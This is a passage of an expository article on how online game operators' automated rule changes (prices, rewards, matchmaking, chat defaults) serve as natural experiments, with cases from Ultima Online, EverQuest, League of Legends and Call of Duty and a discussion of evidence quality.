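# Online Game Populations as Natural Experiments on Automated Rule Changes

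## Online worlds, automated rules and natural experiments

Large online games subject thousands or millions of people to rules that software applies automatically. The operator, the company that runs the game, writes prices, rewards, penalties and limits into the code and can change any of them for everyone with one update. It can also log what each player does before and after the change. Since the early 2000s, economists and other social scientists have used such changes and logs to study how large groups adapt to new incentives, cooperate under them and exploit them. Similar rules can govern AI agents (programs built on AI models that choose and carry out actions over many steps) when many of them share a market or a task, so findings from games may be somewhat useful there too.

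### How an online world works

In *Virtual Worlds*, the economist Edward Castronova (2001) defined a virtual world by three features. Many people can connect to it at once and affect one another. It simulates a physical place where resources are scarce. It keeps running when players leave and stores a record of where everything is and who owns it.

A person pays for an account and acts through one or more characters. In Ultima Online, a medieval fantasy game that opened in 1997, a subscriber paid about $10 a month and could keep up to five characters on each of some 14 worlds, but could play only one at a time. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes how players kept spare characters, or "mules", to scout a dangerous dungeon before the main character went in. Researchers studying such a game therefore can't treat the number of characters as the number of people.

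Each world runs on a server, meaning one running copy of the game with its own population. Games needed multiple servers because in the mid-2000s a single copy could hold only three or four thousand players at once. Castronova (2005) explained in *On the Research Value of Large Games* that EverQuest, another fantasy game, spread about 400,000 players over 40 servers with the same terrain, enemies and quests, though a few had slightly different rules.

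Much of the economy runs through software, though players also trade with each other. EverQuest's automated merchants bought unlimited quantities of any item, so hunters could always sell their loot, and the merchants' prices effectively set hunters' wages. Castronova estimated that the average character earned 319 platinum pieces an hour, or about $3.42 at the black-market exchange rate.

Software can also police players' behavior. In the high-security regions of EVE Online, a game of trade and war in space, an automated fleet destroys the ship of any player who attacks an innocent ship. The fleet arrives after about 19 seconds in the least secure of these regions and about 6 in the safest, according to *CONCORD*, a page on the player-maintained EVE University Wiki. The fleet does not rescue the victim, and an attacker who expects the victim's cargo to be worth more than the lost ship may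 attack anyway.

The rules that create and destroy money are a game's nearest equivalent to a central bank. A source, or "faucet", is a rule that creates currency or goods, such as the coins that appear on a dead monster. A sink, or "drain", is a rule that destroys them, such as a fee that no other player receives. A sale between players is neither, because the coins only change hands. A source can be a line or two of code. *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World* (Castronova, Bell and colleagues, 2008) includes the program that created money in Arden, a small research game with a Shakespearean setting. When a player opened one of the poorer piles of loot, the program drew a random whole number from 1 to 12, added 4, and created that many gold pieces. Changing the 4 to 14 would have raised the average for these piles from 10.5 pieces to 20.5.

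Getting the balance right is difficult. Ultima Online's designers first tried a closed loop, in which a broken sword returned its metal to a common pool that supplied new monsters and their treasure. But players hoarded goods; one character had more than ten thousand identical shirts in his house. The pool ran too low to produce monsters, and players also hoarded whatever the designers added. Simpson reports that the designers finally stopped tying new goods to the pool and let them flow in at a roughly constant rate. Some operators now publish data on these flows. According to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for April, sources of ISK, the game's currency, fell back to about their February level after rising in March.

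All of these are automated rules: prices, reward formulas, penalties or limits that the game's software applies without anyone deciding the individual case.

### One rule, one change

Suppose an operator wants players to mine more ore. A software clerk in the main town pays 10 coins for each crate of ore a player delivers. A nearby shop sells crates of ore for 15 coins each, up to 200 a day, to players who want to practise smithing. The operator then raises the price the clerk pays to 20 coins a crate through a patch, a software update that takes effect for all players at a set time.

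Many players will mine for longer, or give up fishing for mining. Others will organise, so that one digs, one hauls and one guards the road, or a large group occupies the mine and keeps everybody else out. Eventually somebody will notice that the shop sells crates for 15 coins and the clerk buys them for 20, so a player can make 5 coins a crate without mining. That is an exploit, a use of the game's rules or bugs that yields gains the operator did not intend. The code is working correctly, but the operator wanted players to mine and is now paying them to carry crates across a square.

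Simpson recorded real examples of all three responses. Crafting skills in Ultima Online improved with practice, so players made huge numbers of goods that nobody wanted, often using macros, programs that replay mouse clicks. When the automated shopkeepers refused to buy the surplus, many players reported the refusal as a bug. The operator gave way and made the shops buy regardless of demand, but only "say 10 an hour", so that players could not use macros to earn unlimited gold by making shirts. Another group of players organised to buy up every shop's stock of magical reagents, the spell ingredients that only shops sold.

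One exploit involved vendors, automated stalls that sold a player's goods while the player was away. Thieves could not rob a vendor, and its fee depended on the resource value of the stock, not the asking price. Players realised that if they set absurdly high prices, nobody would buy the goods and the stall would serve as cheap, safe storage. The designers then tied the fee to the asking price, which made the trick expensive.

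### Why measures and forecasts fail

Before the patch in the invented example, the number of crates delivered was a fair measure of ore mined, because nobody had a reason to buy a crate for 15 coins and deliver it for 10. It stopped being a fair measure once the pay reached 20. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the original wording, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and then separate several ways this can happen. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that the pattern can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the example, it depended on the shop charging more for a crate than the clerk paid for its delivery.

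The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, about forecasts of government policy in 1976. People's choices depend partly on the rules they face, so a pattern in their past choices may not survive a change in those rules. Suppose the clerk's pay has varied between 8 and 12 coins over the years, and each extra coin has brought in 20 more crates a day. An analyst who extends that line to 20 coins predicts 200 extra crates. But buying crates from the shop and delivering them to the clerk loses money at any pay below 15 coins. The old logs contain no instance of it, so the analyst cannot use them to estimate how many players would start doing it at 20 coins.

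### Natural experiments

So someone has to change the rule and observe the result. But activity in a game also changes for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as school holidays that bring players in or a rival game that draws them away. A natural experiment helps separate the patch's effect from these other influences. It is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people or periods to a condition and not others. The unexposed people or periods serve as a comparison group, which provides an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

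The standard calculation is the difference-in-differences. Suppose the operator raises the clerk's pay on Server A and leaves Server B alone.

| Crates delivered per day | Server A (pay raised) | Server B (pay unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 800 |
| After | 1,500 | 900 |
| Change | +500 | +100 |

The estimated effect is the change on A minus the change on B:

$$(1{,}500 - 1{,}000) - (900 - 800) = 400.$$

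The method assumes that, without the patch, A would have changed by the same amount as B, although the two servers could start at different levels. The estimate also depends on whether that change is measured in crates or as a percentage. Server B grew by 100 crates, or 12.5 percent. If A would also have grown by 12.5 percent, it would have reached 1,125 crates, and the effect is 375. Researchers usually defend the choice with earlier data that show the two servers moving together.

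The figure of 400 is the effect on crates *delivered*. If players bought all 200 of the shop's daily crates and carried them across the square, mining rose by only 200, as the analyst's line predicted. In that case, the forecast was right for mining but gave only half the actual increase in deliveries.

Several things can spoil the estimate, and the most common is probably a patch that changes more than one rule. If the same update opened a richer mine on Server A, the 400 crates are the combined effect of both changes, and these four numbers aren't enough to separate them. Bugs can also spoil the estimate. In Ultima Online's early months, players found a way to clone gold, and a designer told Simpson that the team never learned how well its original economy worked, because "counterfeiting destroyed the 'experiment'".

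Players may also anticipate the patch. If the operator announces the new pay a week ahead, miners have good reason to hold crates back until it takes effect. If they withhold 100 a day beforehand and deliver an extra 100 a day afterwards, Server A's daily deliveries are 900 before the patch and 1,600 after it. The estimated effect is then 600, which is 50% larger than the true figure. A researcher who knows when the announcement went out can reduce this error by excluding the days around the patch from the comparison.

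Players who quit after a rule change can also distort the results. If 60 keen players deliver 14 crates each and 40 casual players deliver 4 each, the average is 10. If the casual players dislike the patch and leave, the average rises to 14 even though nobody delivers more crates. Following the same individuals through the change avoids this error, but the result then describes only those who stayed.

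Spillovers between the groups are the hardest problem to rule out. If miners leave Server B for the better pay on Server A, each crate that moves with them counts twice in the estimate, once as a gain on A and once as a loss on B. Some games make such moves difficult. An EverQuest character normally stayed on its server for life, and Castronova noted that the few paid transfers stripped it of all its cash and equipment. Knowledge can spread between servers more easily. Players of Ultima Online had built thousands of web pages about the game, and Simpson thought it took only hours for every subscriber to hear of a new cheat.

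### The Petri dish proposal

The research programme began with Castronova, who argued in a 2005 paper that EverQuest's servers, identical worlds whose populations had settled on different marketplaces, amounted to 40 runs of the same history. Castronova and Falk (2008), in *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes for the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, proposed creating such experiments deliberately. Researchers would start several servers from the same code, change one variable on one of them, keep the others as controls, and observe how the societies diverged. They conceded that this would be expensive. Arden, a virtual world that was tiny by commercial standards, took a student team almost two years and a $250,000 grant.

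In *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist*, Lehdonvirta objected that game worlds are not isolated from the outside world. Players bring their jobs, families and schooling with them, argue on outside forums, and belong to guilds (player clubs) that move from game to game; an EVE Online representative told him of Chinese guilds with up to a hundred thousand members. This seriously weakens the idea of a game as a separate miniature society. Comparisons between two servers are less affected, because subtracting one server's results from the other's removes outside influences that affect both equally, though not those that reach only one server or pass from one to the other.

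### Grades of evidence

Random assignment is the best way to isolate the effect of a rule. If chance decides which players face the rule and the groups are large enough, skill, age and enthusiasm even out between them. Castronova and colleagues preferred random assignment to regression, which adjusts statistically for other differences, because, they argued, even a long list of adjustments leaves something out.

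Comparisons between identical servers rank next. The servers run the same code, but players choose where to play, and some servers are years older than others. A patch with a comparison group ranks somewhat lower because the inference depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the patch. Most before-and-after studies and most published economic records have no comparison group, so anything else that happened in the same month could also explain the change.

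Case histories isolate a rule's effect least well. They include accounts of exploits, ban waves (when many accounts are closed at once) and accidents like the Corrupted Blood outbreak, a virtual disease that spread out of control in World of Warcraft. They are still useful because they reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. Simulations with AI agents are harder to rank. They isolate a rule's effect almost perfectly, because the researcher can fix every rule and rerun the world at will, but the subjects are not people, and a result applies only to those agents in that simulation until somebody checks it elsewhere.

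## Randomised tests on players

Few randomised tests on game players are public, and the most fully described is also the smallest. Castronova and colleagues ran it in Arden, their Shakespearean research game, to find out whether players in a fantasy world still follow the law of demand, buying less of something when its price goes up.

### One potion at two prices

The players were 43 students from two classes on video games at Indiana University, who received course credit for taking part. The team assigned the 22 whose Social Security numbers ended in 0 to 4 to a world called Arden A, and the 21 whose numbers ended in 5 to 9 to Arden B. Nobody told the students that there were two worlds. The last digit has no plausible connection with how a person plays, although this method isn't strictly random. The groups were almost equal in age, but students in A used computers for 35 hours a week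 and those in B for 29.

The team made Arden B the day before opening by copying Arden A and changing one number, the price of a healing potion. Four merchants near the start of the game sold the potion for 15 gold pieces in A and 30 in B. Over 32 days the students bought 597 potions in A and 324 in B, or 27.14 and 15.43 per student. Purchases per student were 43.1 percent lower at the doubled price. Dividing that fall by the 100 percent price rise gives an elasticity of demand of −0.431.

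The weak point is the statistical test. The game software kept no record of who bought what, so the team counted the potions left in the merchants' stock. That gave them an average for each world but no measure of how much students differed from one another, which a significance test needs. They assumed that the standard deviation was half the average in each world, and calculated

$$t = \frac{27.14 - 15.43}{\sqrt{13.57^2/22 + 7.71^2/21}} \approx 3.50.$$

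With groups of this size, a t above about 2.02 is significant at the 5 percent level. On the team's assumption, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 18 potions per student. But if a few students bought a lot of potions and many bought none, so that the standard deviation equalled the average, t would drop to 1.75 and the interval would run from about −2 to 25, which includes no effect. The result loses significance once the standard deviation passes about 0.87 of the average. A spread that wide is fairly common in shopping data, although Castronova and colleagues thought that only a very high variance would overturn the result.

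The calculation also treats the 43 students as independent, but they weren't, because they could play in groups and talk in class. If one student in Arden A discovered early that potions win fights and told the others, sales there would have risen for a reason unrelated to price.

The sample can probably support the direction of the effect, but not its size. Even the direction is weak evidence of how carefully players weighed the price. Students spent about 407 gold each on potions in A and 463 in B, where the price was doubled. A student who spent a fixed sum on potions regardless of price would have bought 50 percent fewer in B, which is close to what happened. The standard for a "normal" result was also generous. Castronova and colleagues counted elasticities between −2.0 and −0.05 as ordinary, so any fall in purchases of 5 percent or more would have qualified. They conceded that other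 researchers had already found normal economic behaviour in pigeons. Arden is more useful as a demonstration of method, because a small team copied a whole world, changed one price and measured the difference.

### Messages about conduct in League of Legends

Commercial operators have the player numbers that Arden lacked. In League of Legends, made by Riot Games, two teams of five players, often strangers, fight for about half an hour, and insults are common. Jeffrey Lin, a cognitive neuroscientist who led Riot's work on player behaviour, had a team classify the chat from thousands of matches a day. Persistent offenders made up about 1 percent of players and produced only about 5 percent of the abuse. Most of the abuse came from ordinary people having a bad day, so banning the persistent offenders would have removed little of it.

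In late 2012 Riot tested whether one sentence on the screen could change how players behaved. According to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* (2016), the team wrote 24 messages and showed them in three colours and at different moments, which made 216 conditions plus a control group that saw no message. *GDC* (Cummings, 2013), a summary of Lin's talk at the Game Developers Conference, lists the placements as the loading screen, the match or both, which is consistent with the total of 216 (24 × 3 × 3).

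*How Riot Games Used Science to Curb Toxic Behavior*, Zigelman's post for the content-moderation company Spectrum Labs, gives the most detailed figures, as changes relative to the control group.

| Message | Colour | Negative attitude | Verbal abuse | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing teammates after a mistake makes them play worse | Red | −8.34% | −6.22% | −11% |
| Same message | White | No change | No change | No change |
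| Players who cooperate win more games | Blue | −5.13% | −3.64% | −6.22% |
| Same message | Red | No change | No change | No change |
| Who will be the most sportsmanlike player? | Red | +14.86% | +8.64% | +15.15% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone who writes rules. Its question made conduct worse, though an operator judging by the wording alone would have expected an improvement. The role of colour is less clear than the table suggests, because Zigelman also reports that a white message about how many punished players had reformed cut verbal abuse by 6.35 percent.

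It is hard to tell how much of this is luck, because these accounts give percentages without the base rates or the number of matches in each condition. Kotaku put the total at 10 million matches, which would be about 46,000 per condition if Riot divided them evenly. If abuse occurred in 20 percent of matches, a 6 percent cut would mean some 550 fewer abusive matches, far more than chance would produce. If abuse occurred in 2 percent, the same cut would mean 55 fewer, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With 216 conditions to pick from, quite a few would then show such a gap by chance.

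It is also unclear how Riot assigned the messages. Zigelman describes random assignment to accounts, while Lin told The Escapist that every game had a different tip. If Riot assigned messages to accounts, players in different conditions met in the same match. A player who saw the red warning and kept quiet may have spared the nine others, including players in the control group, an argument. The measured effect would then be smaller than the true one.

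Whatever their true size, the improvements were not enough for Riot. Scientific American reported that they were too modest and faded too quickly to change the culture of the game.

### Switching off chat between opponents

Riot also changed the default setting for chat between opposing teams. The chat had been on unless a player turned it off. Riot switched it off for everyone and let players turn it back on. According to Zigelman's figures, negative chat fell by 32.7 percent within a week and positive chat rose by 34.5 percent.

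People often list this among Riot's experiments, but the published accounts describe no random assignment. Kotaku compares the week before the switch with the week after, so this is a before-and-after study. The effect is large and quick enough that the new default very likely caused much of it, though a week is too short to show whether it lasted.

Cummings added that chat had not declined, since 46 to 47 percent of matches had none both before and after. But that share can stay level while players send fewer messages in the other matches. Kotaku reported that more than 80 percent of chat between opponents had been negative. If 80 of every 100 messages were negative and 20 positive, the two changes would leave 54 negative and 27 positive, or 81 in total. If all these figures describe the same chat, players sent about a fifth fewer messages, and part of the improvement came from players chatting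 less.

The default did not solve the problem for good. By October 2021, players had needed to opt in to chat with opponents for years, Game Developer noted. That month Riot disabled this chat altogether in matches arranged by its software, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Riot disables League of Legends /all chat to cut down on toxicity*. Two of the game's leaders explained that bad exchanges still outweighed good ones.

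### Looser matchmaking in Call of Duty

Activision's shooter Call of Duty uses software to decide who plays against whom. The quality of each player's connection counts most, then waiting time, then a group of other factors that includes skill. The software rates a player's skill from past matches and turns the rating into a percentile. A player at the 60th percentile might at first face opponents between the 50th and the 70th, and the range widens the longer the player waits. The software separately limits the skill gap between the best and worst player in a match.

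Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports a test in early 2024 that loosened both limits for half the North American players of Modern Warfare III and kept the normal rules for the other half. Activision did not tell the players, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). After a month, the company divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with its counterpart under the normal rules.

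Players in the lower nine groups were less likely to return within 14 days, and those in the top group were more likely to. Quitting mid-match became more common among 80 percent of players and less common only among the top 10 percent. Lopsided matches, in which one side won by more than 30 points, increased for everyone. Kills per minute fell for roughly the weakest 20 to 30 percent of players, rose for the strongest 10 percent and hardly changed for those in between.

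The size of these effects is much less clear than their direction. Activision showed them in bar charts and called them significant, but gave no sample sizes or margins of error in the text. It conceded that the drop in returning players might look small. Some coverage exaggerated the effect. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* stated that the quit rate rose *by* 80 percent, but Activision had written that it rose *across* 80 percent of players.

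The breakdown by skill is weaker evidence because Activision ranked players by their average rating during the test instead of their rating beforehand. The new rules changed whom people played and may have changed their ratings, so the weakest tenth under one set of rules may not be quite comparable to the weakest tenth under the other. This wouldn't affect the overall comparison, in which Activision also found fewer players returning.

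Other tests support the main finding. Loosening the limits in a similar way in the 2019 Modern Warfare reduced player numbers, and so did a version that protected only the weakest quarter of players. When Activision tightened the limits in Modern Warfare III, the effects reversed. Quitting fell for 90 percent of players, and the strongest did worse. The company did not adopt the tighter rules, saying that it wanted a balance, so it evidently was not deciding by the majority's quit rate alone.

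### Effects that appear only at full scale

Activision's main argument for matching by skill is that, without it, weak players would leave, then the next weakest would start losing more and leave in turn, until only experts remained. The company predicted that removing skill from matchmaking entirely would erode the player base within a few months, but it did not observe this in the test. It could happen only if players left faster than new ones arrived, and a month-long test on half a region can't establish that they would.

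A test on some players can mislead because it leaves the rest of the world under the old rule. Suppose the invented clerk who buys ore raises the price to 20 coins a crate for only 10 of 1,000 players. The nearby shop sells 200 crates a day at 15 coins, so each of the ten can buy 20 crates, resell them to the clerk and make 100 coins a day. If all 1,000 players got the new price, they would compete for the same 200 crates and gain an average of 1 coin each, so the test would exaggerate each player's profit a hundredfold. It would also tempt the other 990 to sell their ore to the ten, which would lower deliveries in the comparison group and further inflate the estimate.

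Each merchant in Arden stocked 1,000 potions at a fixed price, so one student's purchases never affected what another paid. This kept purchases in one group from distorting results in the other, but it also removed the feedback that sets prices in a market between players. In Call of Duty, the groups can still influence each other, because friends can play together even when the software has put them in different groups. Activision acknowledged that this mixes the groups in some test designs and promised a later paper on its methods.

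Time is the other constraint. Arden was open for 32 days, Activision reported on one month, and Lin (2015) said Riot's message test lasted four weeks. A short test can overstate the effect of a warning, which loses its novelty, and understate the effect of an exploit, which spreads as players discover it. In *Q&A with Riot's Jeffrey Lin, Ph.D* (Cummings, 2013), Lin said that reports of bad behaviour jump for a while whenever Riot launches a new feature in its reporting system, because the launch reminds people that they can complain. An analyst who counted reports in the first week could conclude that behaviour had got worse. Matchmaking also has slow effects, since each result influences whether and how a person plays next. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes a mathematical model built around that dependence, though the work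 simulates policies and is not a randomised test.

### Results that operators keep

An operator decides which tests to publish, and when. If it tests 20 changes that have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent, and outsiders may hear only about that one.

Riot was unusually open, but it released only a handful of its 216 comparisons. When Cummings asked for more in July 2013, Lin replied that the team was not ready to discuss them. Lin put the reduction in verbal abuse at up to 5 percent in that interview and at 10 percent in The Escapist, and the number of players at over 30 million in 2013 and 67 million in 2015. The figures may differ because they refer to different messages or ways of counting, but readers cannot check this from talks and interviews. Riot does deserve some credit for publicising the question that backfired.

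Activision's 2024 paper defended a policy that many players disliked, and the company has since moved away from it. In October 2025 its studio Treyarch announced that Black Ops 7 would launch with "minimal skill consideration" as the default, as PC Gamer reported. Treyarch had tried the approach in a playlist during the game's public trial. Players chose whether to use that playlist, so its popularity could not show how everybody would respond to it as a default. Activision (2024) had considered a playlist that ignored skill and had not ruled it out, but it expected from past tests that weak and middling players would mostly avoid it.

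The launch applied nearly the rule that Activision had warned about to a whole population, but the company released no figures to test its warning. In July 2026 it changed the system again, citing a year of "player data and community feedback", but GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* contains no numbers from that year. Mahmoud, in *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*, wished Activision had provided a full document instead of a short post. Outsiders can do little to test the system themselves. GamesRadar+ described a test in which one YouTube creator compared connection speeds over about ten matches on an established account and ten on a new one, and inferred that skill still mattered more than Treyarch had implied.

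## Identical servers with different histories

Researchers who can't see an operator's tests can still compare its servers. The shared rules are a plausible cause when every copy of a world ends up alike, but if the copies differ, something besides the rules must explain the difference, perhaps who arrived first or what they happened to try. Castronova described EverQuest's 40 servers as reruns of one history, citing as evidence that players gathered to trade in different places on different servers.

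### Why traders need to agree on a place

In 2001 EverQuest had no central market. The map was divided into dozens of zones, and a seller typed an offer into an auction channel that only players in the same zone could read. An interested buyer replied privately, the two agreed on a price, and their characters then had to stand close together to exchange the goods. Buyers and sellers therefore wanted to be in the same zone.

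Game theorists call this a coordination game. Castronova used a version from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two players each choose X or Y. They get a reward only if their choices match, but each prefers a different match. M stands for any amount of something both players want.

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | Player 1 gets M, Player 2 gets M + 1 | Both get 0 |
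| Player 1 chooses Y | Both get 0 | Player 1 gets M + 1, Player 2 gets M |

Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will choose X with probability p. Choosing X is then worth pM on average, and choosing Y is worth (1 − p)(M + 1), so X is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{M+1}{2M+1}.$$

If M is 10, the threshold is 11/21, or about 52 percent. Player 1 prefers to meet at Y, but will go to X if Player 2 seems slightly more likely than not to be there. If the players have no history together, a public announcement of "X" can lead both to choose it without changing any payoff. Once both have been choosing X for months, p is close to 1, and a player who tries Y alone gets nothing. Castronova described such arrangements as powerful and fragile. A player who abandons one unilaterally loses by it, but it can collapse overnight if everyone's expectations change together.

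### Forty markets in EverQuest

In August 2001, Castronova asked EverQuest players which zone they would go to if they had a somewhat uncommon item to sell quickly at a fair price. He told them to ignore travel time and had them write in their own answers. More than 3,600 players took the survey, according to Jones (2015), and Castronova based his list of markets on 3,375 answers, about 84 per server.

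On 35 of the 40 servers, at least 80 percent of respondents named the same zone. But a count from Castronova's list shows that this zone differed from server to server.

| Main market | Servers opened by March 1999 | Later servers, ordinary opening | Later servers, split from older ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Commons | 14 | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| Greater Faydark | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| North Freeport | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

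Each place had advantages as a market. The East Commons market was in a tunnel at a crossroads, free of monsters, where sellers could tell buyers to meet them "at the second torch". Greater Faydark had a bank and two sites from which wizards and druids could transport people across the world, but it was far to the east. North Freeport had a bank and looked like a market, with stalls and software-run merchants. But evil characters, a normal choice for players, needed workarounds to trade there, because guards in most cities chased and killed them.

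Castronova thought East Commons probably had the most advantages, but they weren't decisive, because on 13 of the 40 servers the main market was elsewhere. On servers where it was in Freeport, evil characters had to trade there despite the inconvenience, because everyone else did. Two servers picked at random would have had different main markets about half the time.

When a server became crowded, the operator sometimes opened a new one and let established characters move there. These splits also tested whether players brought their trading habits with them. In all seven, players on the old servers had traded in East Commons. On the new servers, players settled on East Commons in three cases, Greater Faydark in three and North Freeport in one. Players used East Commons on ten of the 17 later servers that opened in the ordinary way, so the arrival of veterans doesn't seem to have made that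 market any more likely. Seven cases can't rule out a modest effect, however, and other players could start new characters on a split server, which diluted any influence the veterans' habits had.

### The Bazaar

About a year after the survey, the operator added a zone called the Bazaar. Players could reach it easily from almost anywhere, and banks were close by. Money weighed nothing there, and the guards left evil characters alone. Players could also turn their characters into automated merchants, and buyers could search the merchants' goods through an interface like eBay's. Castronova reports that the old markets emptied on every server.

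The designers had already given every city a spacious, safe trading area with merchants and a bank nearby, and some of these areas lay directly on trade routes. Apart from North Freeport, they were almost always deserted. Castronova concluded that designating a place as a market cannot make a whole population use it if it is inconvenient.

The contrast is useful to anyone who designs rules, although it doesn't reveal which feature of the Bazaar was responsible for the effect. The operator announced the Bazaar prominently, which could have shifted everyone's expectations at once, as in Schelling's game. The Bazaar also offered better services than any existing market. Automated selling changed the coordination problem itself, because a buyer no longer had to be in the right zone when somebody typed an offer. All the servers got these changes together. To separate the effect of the announcement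 from that of the software, the operator would have had to announce a new market without automated selling on some servers, or add automated selling to the old markets on others.

### How well controlled the experiment was

Castronova's abstract overstates the case when it describes the natural experiments as "perfectly controlled on every relevant factor". The paper itself mentions differences in the servers' ages, their rules and how players sorted themselves among them.

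Server age seems to matter, since none of the nine Greater Faydark markets was on one of the 16 oldest servers. If those nine markets had been spread randomly across the 40 servers, the chance of missing all 16 would have been about 1 in 200. Nobody predicted this pattern, so the figure somewhat exaggerates its significance, but it suggests that more than luck was involved. Castronova suggested that changes to the game might have altered the zones' relative advantages, in which case the later populations chose under different conditions from the earlier ones.

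The rules differed less, but they don't explain the results as neatly as Castronova hoped. Four of the listed servers allowed players to attack one another more freely than usual. Castronova argued that danger discourages people from gathering, which fits two of these servers, where only 69 percent of respondents agreed on the market, but not the other two, where 89 and 93 percent agreed. Some of the Greater Faydark markets are also doubtful. On four of those nine servers, fewer than 70 percent named the zone, and on one, Lanys T'vyl, the finding rests on five of 14 respondents.

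Self-selection is harder to assess. Players chose their servers, and two of the 40 catered to Europeans. News also travelled between servers, so the 40 histories weren't fully independent.

The most convincing evidence comes from servers that opened on the same day. Bristlebane and Innoruuk both opened on 26 March 1999 without special rules. On Bristlebane 88 percent named East Commons, while on Innoruuk 88 percent named North Freeport. Players settled on East Commons on four of the five servers that opened on 17 February 1999, and on North Freeport on the fifth, Xegony. Neither age nor special rules can explain these differences. An early accident that reinforced itself seems the more likely cause, though the populations might have wanted different things from the start.

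### Shared and individual rewards in Dark Age of Camelot

Castronova's other case came from Dark Age of Camelot, a fantasy game in which three realms, Albion, Midgard and Hibernia, fight each other. Each realm had a battleground with castles, and the largest castles held relics that made every player in that realm more powerful. The designers expected armies to defend their own relics and raid other realms' relics, and they expected the fighting to move between the three battlegrounds.

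Instead, most players spent most of their time in one battleground, Emain Macha, in loose mobs that repeatedly charged and retreated. Relics rarely changed hands. Castronova attributed this largely to the reward formula. Players earned points individually for killing enemies, while the whole realm shared the benefit of a captured relic.

An invented example shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose a relic is worth 3 points to each of a realm's 1,000 players, and capturing it takes a one-hour raid by 100 of them. Each raider could instead earn 10 points by spending that hour in a mob battle. The raid would bring the realm 3,000 points and the battle only 1,000. But a player who skips a successful raid still gets the 3 points and earns 10 more in the battle, so each player does better by leaving the raid to others.

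The players still had to coordinate to find each other. Emain Macha was open and nearly flat, so enemies were easy to spot and invisible attackers had fewer places to hide. Hibernia's players had to walk much farther than the invaders to reach it, but they went because the fighting was there. Castronova writes that the fighting stopped concentrating in Emain Macha after a later patch changed the terrain.

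This is weaker evidence than the EverQuest markets, as Castronova conceded, because it rests on the impressions of people who had played the game rather than on a survey. The fighting settled in the same place on all of the 20 or more servers, so the terrain may have determined where it settled, with little influence from history. The effect of the reward formula is even less certain. Every server rewarded individuals for kills and shared the benefit of relics, and none had ranks that could give binding orders, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the lack of command. Players had a lot of fun in the mob battles, and Castronova considered the design a success, although it produced behaviour that the designers had not expected.

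### A new server in EverQuest II

These two studies relied on a survey and on observation. For the sequel to EverQuest, researchers obtained the operator's own records. According to Sony Online Entertainment's *SOE Contributes Gaming Data to Research Project*, the company shared more than 60 terabytes of EverQuest II server logs with academics, after removing personal details and the content of chats. Castronova, the communication researcher Dmitri Williams and colleagues used 314 million transactions to ask whether a game economy behaves like a national one. They published the results in 2009 as *As real as real?*

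The team used measures from national accounts. It matched game items to ordinary categories, counting bread as food, armour as clothing, and leather and herbs as materials. It then tracked the price of a basket of these goods and calculated each server's gross domestic product (GDP) by adding up the value of final goods sold. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, the researchers converted game money into dollars at the prices it fetched on markets such as eBay. On one server, GDP was between $11 and $14 per registered user per month.

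That figure probably understates production, because GDP counts what people sell, and Williams noted that players seem to consume much of what they make. The university's comparison with incomes in Liberia and Burundi means little, since nobody has to live on what a character earns in a few evenings a week.

Prices were volatile. One server had inflation of more than 50 percent in five months, which would be about 165 percent a year if it continued. The team attributed it to an influx of money and changes in population, in line with the quantity theory of money. The theory starts from the equation

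$$MV = PQ,$$

in which M is now the money supply, V the number of times each coin changes hands in a period, P the price level and Q the quantity of goods sold. If V stays the same and money grows faster than output, prices must rise. In *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*, an undergraduate thesis, Rempel (2020) summarises the findings for EverQuest II: prices moved in the same direction as the money supply and in the opposite direction to population.

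Both movements fit the theory, but the test was weak. According to Rempel, the researchers had only four months of data and ran no regressions, so they checked the direction of the changes, not their size. Two series can easily rise together over such a short period for unrelated reasons. When Rempel ran a regression on 97 months of data from EVE Online, a 1 percent increase in the money supply was associated with a 0.19 percent fall in prices. He attributed the fall to updates that made production more efficient.

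While the researchers were collecting data, a new server with the same rules opened, which they had not arranged. Its economic totals soon came very close to those of the established servers. The researchers summed this up as "code is law". *Going Out of Business* (Drachen, Riley and colleagues, 2016) explains the phrase as meaning that a virtual world's design largely explains its macroeconomic outcomes. The paper also mentions work by Morrison and Fontenla, who found prices converging on all eight World of Warcraft servers they studied.

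This result is compatible with the EverQuest markets, where identical code led to different outcomes, if the code constrains some things more tightly than others. The software sets how much money a monster drops and how much leather a suit of armour requires, so players have limited room to push total output or the money supply far from the usual level. In EverQuest, it did not set where people traded, and several places were suitable.

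But "code is law" goes beyond the evidence. All the servers ran the same code, so comparing them could not show what different code would have done. The servers also had similar players, and people starting on the new one could have known from experience which goods were worth making and what they should cost. With only one new server, the researchers could not tell how much of the convergence came from this shared knowledge.

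### Minecraft servers that choose their own rules

The building game Minecraft has the variation in rules that EverQuest II lacked. Anyone can run a server as its administrator and choose its automated rules by installing plugins, small programs that alter the game. The Lockette plugin lets players lock their storage against thieves. LogBlock keeps a public record of what has happened to each object, which makes vandals easier to trace, and WorldBorder limits the size of the map to save disk space.

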